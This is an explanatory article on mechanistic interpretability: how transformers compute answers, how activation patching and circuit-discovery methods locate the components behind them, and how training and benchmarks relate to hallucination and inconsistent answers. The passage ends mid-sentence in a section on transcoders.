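# Tracing circuits and neurons in language models to understand reasoning and reduce false or inconsistent answers

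## What happens inside a language model when it answers

A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods, reason badly from true premises, and contradict themselves from one conversation to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out why by tracing which parts of the model did what to produce an answer, roughly as a programmer reverse-engineers compiled software. They hope that if they can find the step where an answer went wrong, they can also repair it.

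### From prompt to next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, and from then on each token position has its own running list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

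The rest of the model is a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. A layer has two parts, an attention part that moves information between token positions and an MLP part ("multi-layer perceptron") that processes the information at each position separately. For the stream $x$ at one position, a layer therefore does this:

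$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The MLP part reads the stream after the attention part has added to it. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the stream before each part reads it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

The attention part consists of several attention heads working side by side. At position $i$, a head adds

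$$W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight the head gives to position $j$, either an earlier position or the current one. The head computes these weights afresh for every prompt. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ stay fixed after training and determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head looks and what it copies are separate computations. Either can go wrong while the other works.

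The MLP part consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define a neuron as a single unit in the middle of the MLP whose output is one number, its activation. Each neuron also has a fixed output vector $v_k$, learned in training, and it adds its activation times that vector to the stream:

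$$\text{MLP output} = \sum_k a_k v_k$$

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the running sum, scaled by the neuron's activation. An activation of zero adds nothing, and a negative activation adds the vector in the opposite direction. Each attention head also has its own term in the sum. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains this algebra for newcomers. It is harder to determine what a neuron's term means, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers study learned features instead.

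After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the logit $\ell_t$ of token $t$, and the model turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

The software then picks a token, either by taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one. The random draw is one reason the same question can get two different answers.

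In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued with "Austin". To produce that answer, its attention heads have to carry information about Dallas to the last position, and "Austin" has to receive the highest logit. Although the prompt doesn't contain the word "Texas", Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of an internal "Texas" step between Dallas and Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut from the prompt to the answer.

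A single head or neuron rarely accounts for a result like that, so researchers usually look for a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea in *Zoom In*, which studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1. They defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made of features and the weighted connections between them, and showed, for instance, how simple curve detectors feed into more refined ones. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, starting with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs, because they had made much less progress in understanding MLPs.

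### Three ways for an answer to fail

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a model. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The chatbots gave three different titles that each sounded like a real machine learning thesis, but all the titles and years they gave were wrong.

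In a faulty reasoning step, the model has the information it needs but derives the wrong answer from it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3; the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. The split into tokens probably contributes to the error, since a model that receives "EEP" as one unit is not given the three letters individually. Kalai and colleagues also class this error as a hallucination, of the kind that contradicts the prompt. A separate name is still useful because supplying a missing fact about the world would not have fixed the error.

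A model is inconsistent when it gives different answers to questions that call for the same answer. DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn, so these dates are also hallucinations, and the two categories overlap. People can spot a contradiction without knowing the correct answer, because at least two of three conflicting dates must be wrong. But consistent answers can also be false, since a model can repeat the same falsehood every time.

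Each failure can spread false beliefs. Invented facts are the best documented, because lawyers have filed them in court. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. The count may reflect the models lawyers were using more than the newest ones. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by Губайловский in a Russian magazine, reported that Stanford researchers found the latest models almost never cite works that do not exist.

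Faulty reasoning is harder for a reader to catch than a false statement. The premises may all be true, and a reader who confirms this has some reason to accept the conclusion. Contradictory answers leave two people who asked the same question with opposite beliefs, each able to cite the same chatbot. They also make asking again a less reliable check. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact named the first report of its AI benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which describes this problem.

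### Why the answer does not reveal the cause

Suppose a model had completed the Dallas prompt with "Houston". It might have failed to connect Dallas to Texas. It might have reached Texas but retrieved the largest city instead of the capital. Or it might have completed both steps and given "Austin" a high score, but a strong direct association between Dallas and Houston gave "Houston" a higher one. We can't tell which of these happened from the output alone, because each final logit is a sum of separate contributions and the same total can come from different combinations.

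The right repair depends on why the answer is false. A fact that the model never learned has to come from further training or from a document in the prompt. If the model has learned the fact but a competing signal overrides it, weakening that signal might be enough. When the model has no relevant information, the best outcome is abstention, meaning that it declines to answer or says that it does not know.

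Lindsey and colleagues note that the reasoning a model writes down often misrepresents the computation that produced its answer, so asking the model to explain itself is not enough to establish how it reached that answer. A correct answer is not enough either. The model could have produced "Austin" entirely from a memorised phrase, and researchers had to experiment on its internals to show that a Texas step also contributed.

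### Why training leads models to guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without examining the model's internals. Their argument has one part for each of the two main stages of training.

The first stage, pretraining, fits the model to a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task: looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. They build a test from equal parts true statements and random plausible errors, and use the model itself as the judge by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

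$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, and pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. A model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones, at about twice its error rate on the test.

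For arbitrary facts, which have no pattern to learn, the bound depends on the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

The second stage, post-training, turns the pretrained model into an assistant and could in principle teach it to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Under ordinary right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and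 deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. A model that is right with probability $p$ then scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ points on average by answering. This is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $t$, so a model whose chance of being right is below the threshold scores better by abstaining.

The pretraining result is a theorem, but it applies only to calibrated models fresh from pretraining, a narrower scope than people sometimes assume. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, as *Innovation* (2026) explains, defines a fact as anything the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement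 absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The post-training argument, which is based on incentives, is persuasive but does not measure how much hallucination the scoring rules cause.

All of this is compatible with an explanation in terms of circuits. The proof doesn't use the transformer's structure, so although it can predict roughly how often a model will get birthdays wrong, it cannot identify the heads or neurons behind a particular wrong date. Lindsey and colleagues start from the same premise, that pretraining rewards plausible guesses, and look for what later training added. When they had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it produced "Pickleball". When they asked the same model as a chat assistant, it replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Post-training had added a mechanism that suppresses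 the guess, and researchers can find such a mechanism, test it and perhaps strengthen it. Developers can both repair it and change the scoring rules.

### How often current models get facts wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a current benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (correct minus incorrect) of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which gives it a hallucination rate above 50%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss puts Carbon's rate at 4.2% and its accuracy at 45% or more, so it answered at most 2.3% of all questions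 wrongly. The questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, because the testers removed those that models had largely mastered.

A model can answer more questions correctly without guessing less. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it also offered an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right, up from 63.6%, and the two changes cancelled out in the overall score. Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 on questions it had to answer from memory and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Marking that treated wrong answers and abstentions alike would have shown only an improvement in both models.

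The nearest current figure for inconsistency comes from Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026) in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, so even it is not fully dependable on easy questions.

Anthropic's testers also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer despite being uncertain about it. Anthropic reported this in July 2026 in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies its release.

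## Finding the parts of a model that an answer depends on

Benchmarks measure how often a model answers wrongly, but repairing a particular wrong answer also requires knowing which components produced it. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads, and most of them have no effect on any given answer. The main way to find the ones that do is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes.

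### Swapping activations between two prompts

The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a behaviour narrow enough to score, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
2. Write a clean prompt, on which the model does this, and a corrupted prompt that changes only the information the behaviour needs. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that their positions line up.
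3. Choose a measure. The usual one is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
4. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations. Then run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the clean run and let the later layers recompute.
5. Record how far the measure moves, and repeat for every other component.

To take an invented example, suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and patching a certain head into the corrupted run raises it to 2.5. The head restores

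$$\frac{2.5-(-1.0)}{4.0-(-1.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 70\%$$

of the difference. These percentages don't have to add up to 100 across components, since two heads that carry the same information could each restore 70%.

The swap also works in the other direction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes denoising, which restores a clean value in a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient, from noising, which puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether it is necessary. Suppose noising the same head lowers the logit difference only from 4.0 to 3.5. Then the head is nearly sufficient to produce the answer, but the model can still produce the answer without it, probably because something else does the same job.

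The choice of measure also matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Mary-and-John task under the name indirect object identification. Across 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but the right name's average probability was only 49%. Much of the remaining probability went to words unrelated to the choice between the two names. The logit difference excludes those words, as well as the effect of any component that merely makes both names more likely.

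Some researchers ablate a component, meaning they remove its contribution instead of swapping it. The simplest method is to set the activation to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value. They used average activations instead. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer activations from a second prompt, because the component then takes only values that occur in actual use.

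### Tracing connections and cutting the cost

Causal tracing is a form of denoising for questions that have no natural corrupted version. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the best MLP layer recovered 6.6 points and restoring attention only 1.6, so Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject. The method needs no second prompt, but the noise can push the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

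Path patching separates a component's direct effect on the output from effects that pass through later heads, which patching the whole component cannot do. It changes what one component sends to one chosen receiver, holds the other attention heads between them fixed, and recomputes only what comes after the receiver. Wang and colleagues devised it to find connections between components, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turned it into a general formalism. Path patching alone identifies which heads matter, but researchers need other experiments to learn what those heads do, as *The Same But Different* (2024) notes in a comparison of models trained on different languages.

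Exact patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, needed 97 minutes for the attention heads alone on their slowest task. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. If a component's activation is $h$ on the clean prompt and $h'$ on the corrupted one, the effect of swapping them on the measure $m$ is roughly

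$$m(h') - m(h) \approx (h' - h)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once, so the amount of computation no longer grows with the number of components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP's scores with the effects measured by actual patching. They found a weak relationship ($R^2 = 0.27$), with the estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In a case they examined closely, the measure followed a curve as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, whereas the gradient gives a straight-line estimate.

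EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points, often five, between the corrupted and clean inputs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that the improvement depends on the task. When the model had to name the category a thing belongs to, a 2,000-edge circuit from one version of EAP-IG fully reproduced the behaviour, while one from plain EAP reproduced about half of it. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 80%. Researchers still use EAP-IG on fairly recent models. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B and kept the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the logit difference.

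*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduces a method that keeps a connection when the vector one component writes closely resembles the input of the next. It needs no corrupted prompt or intervention, so it is useful for a first look at a prompt that has no obvious contrast, but resemblance is not evidence that the answer depends on the connection. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends forming hypotheses with methods that need little compute and confirming them with causal methods that need more. In practice, that means screening the whole model with gradients, then running actual patching on the shortlist.

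### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task is the best-known complete example. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and it uses 1.1% of the possible pairs of an attention head and a token position.

| Class of head | What it does in "…Mary and John…, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Signals at the second "John" that this name has appeared before |
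| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | Uses that copy to signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Stops the name movers from attending to "John" |
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Pushes the output away from the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers stop working |

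Together the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the one that is left.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. Their corrupted prompts were sentences with three unrelated names. Path patching from each head straight to the logits showed that three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), strongly pushed the output towards the right name, while 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away. The first three heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, they passed the residual stream at name tokens through each head's fixed matrices and converted the result into logits. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find what makes these heads attend to "Mary", they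 used path patching into the part of each head that controls where it attends, and found four S-inhibition heads. They found the earlier classes of heads by repeating this step.

The explanation covers attention only. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP layer after the first, but it failed when they knocked out all of them. They did not determine what those layers contribute. The work also took much human judgement. Software can now find most of the relevant parts, but explaining what they do still largely requires people, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

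### Scoring circuits and the methods that find them

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. It is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones. One way to test completeness is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit's performance drops much more than the model's, the circuit is missing something. The indirect-object circuit did much better than a naive alternative but failed the hardest of these tests.

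Mueller and colleagues express faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(N)$ is the logit difference of the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the difference with every component corrupted, and $m(C)$ is the difference with everything outside the circuit corrupted. The formula applies the calculation from the worked example to a set of components instead of one head. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the whole model, and a value above 1 means that the circuit's logit difference favors the right answer more strongly.

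The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each method, it plots the faithfulness of circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. The area under the curve is the CPR score, where higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 is the CMD score, where 0 is best. The table gives some of the CMD scores.

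| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Indirect object, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiple choice, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | too large | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
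| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Information flow routes beat random circuits in most cases, but not on the indirect-object task with Llama. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because it takes so much compute that they had to use fewer examples, and because it tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together.

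Entrants in a 2025 competition on the same benchmark improved on these scores (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised CPR on the GPT-2 indirect-object task from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between resamples of the data. This gave some of the best CMD scores but did badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama, where CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

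The largest jump came in September 2026 with *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which learns a ranking of components by gradient descent. At each training step, the method picks a circuit size at random, corrupts everything ranked below that size, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the answer. It took first place on the leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score only about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues point out that CPR rewards this and gives most of its weight to large circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on 12 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka 1.0 on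 the sum of 1 − CMD, where 12 would be perfect, although Matryoshka's smallest circuits recovered the behaviour sooner. CMD is the more relevant score for finding out why a model gives a wrong answer, because the aim is to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes.

### Other components compensate

Wang and colleagues' backup name movers copy the name only when the regular ones are disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of self-repair between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so would encourage backups to form.

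Compensation between heads can reverse their ranking by importance. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted each group of heads in the GPT-2 circuit separately, the name movers had an effect of only 0.14 and the backups 0.74. Corrupting the name movers changes little because the backups take over their role, but no other component does the same for the backups. When they repeated the test while holding later components at their clean values, so that those components could not respond, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This ranking fits what the heads do in the intact model.

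Holding every later component fixed is not a general fix, because it gave worse rankings overall on GPT-2 and Llama. Scoring heads in groups helped more consistently. JuntaLearner, which starts with large groups and gradually shrinks them, improved the predicted scores on all three models tested. However, with one configuration per model, it only just beat exact patching of single heads at finding heads whose removal destroys the behaviour (0.65 against 0.64, where 1 is best).

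Removing a circuit can also harm the model's performance on other tasks. On four of five tasks, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest in Qwen3-1.7B disrupted the target behaviour about as well as the best methods did. On three of the five, however, it harmed the model's other tasks more than the target. Anyone trying to fix a wrong answer by switching off a circuit therefore has to check that unrelated answers stay the same, as well as that the wrong one changes.

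### Several circuits fit the same behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$, or both is perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 rules out the circuit with only $B$, which predicts 0 while the network outputs 1. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under all such interventions. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

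Small trained networks show the same ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed all 56 logic formulas of limited depth for the XOR function ("one or the other but not both") and found that four of them mapped validly onto a single network.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different-looking circuits in language models do different things. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), using words of different frequency and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections but worked about as well on each other's words. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeat runs on words of the same frequency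 also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

The study also found that many evaluations overstate a circuit's accuracy because they keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, not just the connections that the method selected. The extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing only the selected connections and keeping those that appear in most runs.

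### Results depend on the comparison

A patching experiment can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", both prompts repeat a name. A head that registers "some name is repeated" has nearly the same activation in both, so patching it has almost no effect. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, patching the same head has a clear effect. This is why Wang and colleagues chose unrelated names, and why Mueller and colleagues say that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task.

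The wording of the clean prompts also matters. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit that EAP found in GPT-2 using ordinary two-name prompts had a faithfulness of 0.07 on those prompts. A circuit found using a variant with filler scored 0.33 on the same ordinary prompts. Neither circuit explains the model well, and the difference suggests that EAP's choice of connections is partly noise when the circuit contains only 5% of them.

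*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four automated methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the model's own answer less often on new prompts. Faithfulness scores also depend on what replaces the parts outside the circuit. A separate test used altered versions of a published circuit for completing a year range with a later year. The worse of two versions got the better score 4.4% of the time when the replacement activations came from other prompts. When the replacements were zeros, this happened 53.4% of the time, and the version with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points worse.

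We should expect some disagreement, because the faithfulness score measures how close the probabilities are, while the test counts matching answers. The test is also an imperfect standard, since it too replaces activations outside the circuit. But a gap of 25 points is too large for near-ties to explain, and on this evidence zeros are a poor replacement.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

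Several interpretability methods, including some based on interventions, produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, for example, sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, often got similar interpretability scores on trained and random models. Méloux and colleagues argue that this is the same problem as in a neuroscience study that showed a dead salmon pictures of people in social situations while it was in an MRI scanner. Standard analyses found that regions of the salmon's brain predicted social emotions.

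Their remedy is a significance test. The researcher runs the method on the real model and computes a score $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the explanation, such as a circuit's faithfulness. Then the researcher randomises the model's weights $B$ times, runs the same method on each random version, and computes the score $T^{(b)}$ each time. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

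If none of 20 random versions matches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 versions, it can fall to 0.0099. The method has to run again on every version, but the model needs no retraining.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance, which would normally count as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat the randomised versions. The words carry much of the information, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to detect. In a third test, on the locations of places in Pythia-160m, probes on the final layers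 clearly beat the randomised versions, so the test does not reject every probe result.

They also ask researchers to specify in advance which behaviour, inputs and interventions an explanation covers, to repeat the analysis with different data and random seeds, and to report all the explanations that fit equally well. Reporting them all matters most for circuits, because the significance test can't distinguish between $A$ and $B$ in the two-unit example. Outperforming a random network is also weak evidence for a circuit, since a random network usually can't do the task at all. Partly trained versions of the same model, which Méloux and colleagues also suggest, would make a harder comparison, but all three of their demonstrations use probes and fully or mostly random weights.

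## Choosing what to study: neurons or learned features

The indirect-object circuit leaves out the MLP layers, although GPT-2 small needs them for the task. Patching a whole MLP layer shows only that something inside it matters. To find out what, researchers have to divide the layer into smaller units, and they disagree about which units to use. Some use the layer's own neurons. Others train a second network to find features, which are directions in the model's activations that each tend to represent one recognisable concept. The choice affects any later diagnosis. If a model answers "Houston" instead of "Austin" and a researcher blames a "Houston" unit, the explanation is right only if the unit represents Houston and the model uses it.

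### Why researchers moved away from neurons

Polysemantic neurons respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. These neurons make a trace ambiguous because a neuron's activation alone doesn't show which of its triggers was present.

Cammarata recalls in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that early attempts to read language models neuron by neuron went badly. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

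The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features. The model can place them 120 degrees apart:

$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

In each pair, the first number is the first neuron's activation and the second is the second neuron's. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. When only A is present, the dot product is 1 for A and −½ for B and C, which becomes 0, so all three readings are correct. When A and B are both present, each reads as ½ instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together, which is true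 of most concepts in text. However, it makes the neurons hard to interpret, because the second neuron's activation goes up for B and down for C, and the first neuron responds to all three features.

A real layer has thousands of dimensions and can fit far more directions than that at nearly right angles to each other, so any two features can interfere much less. If models store features this way, researchers can't recover them by examining neurons one at a time and have to find the directions some other way.

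Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one explanation of it. Two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the two neurons that represent them. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the model has as many neurons as features and so doesn't need to compress them.

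### How a second network learns the features

To train a sparse autoencoder, which turns activations into a few active features, researchers leave the language model itself unchanged and proceed like this:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations $x$ at one place, such as the residual stream after a middle layer.
2. Turn each $x$ into a longer list of feature activations, $f = g(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})$. The function $g$ is usually one that sets negative values to zero.
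3. Rebuild the original from those features, $\hat x = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{pre}}$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.
4. Adjust the matrices and offsets to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

5. After training, look at the texts on which each feature is most active and describe what they have in common.

The first term of $\mathcal{L}$ is the reconstruction error. Alone it would be useless, since a network with more features than inputs can copy the input without finding anything meaningful. The second term penalizes every active feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a feature with an activation of 2 adds 0.2 to the total, so training keeps it active only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.2. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only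 the $k$ largest activations, which fixes the number of active features.

A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives what goes into an MLP layer and learns to predict what comes out, so the first term of the objective becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x)-\hat y\rVert^2$, where $\hat y$ is the transcoder's output. An autoencoder describes the state of the model at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a computation. That makes it better suited to tracing. Each feature has a direction $e_i$ that it reads and another that it writes, and its activation is

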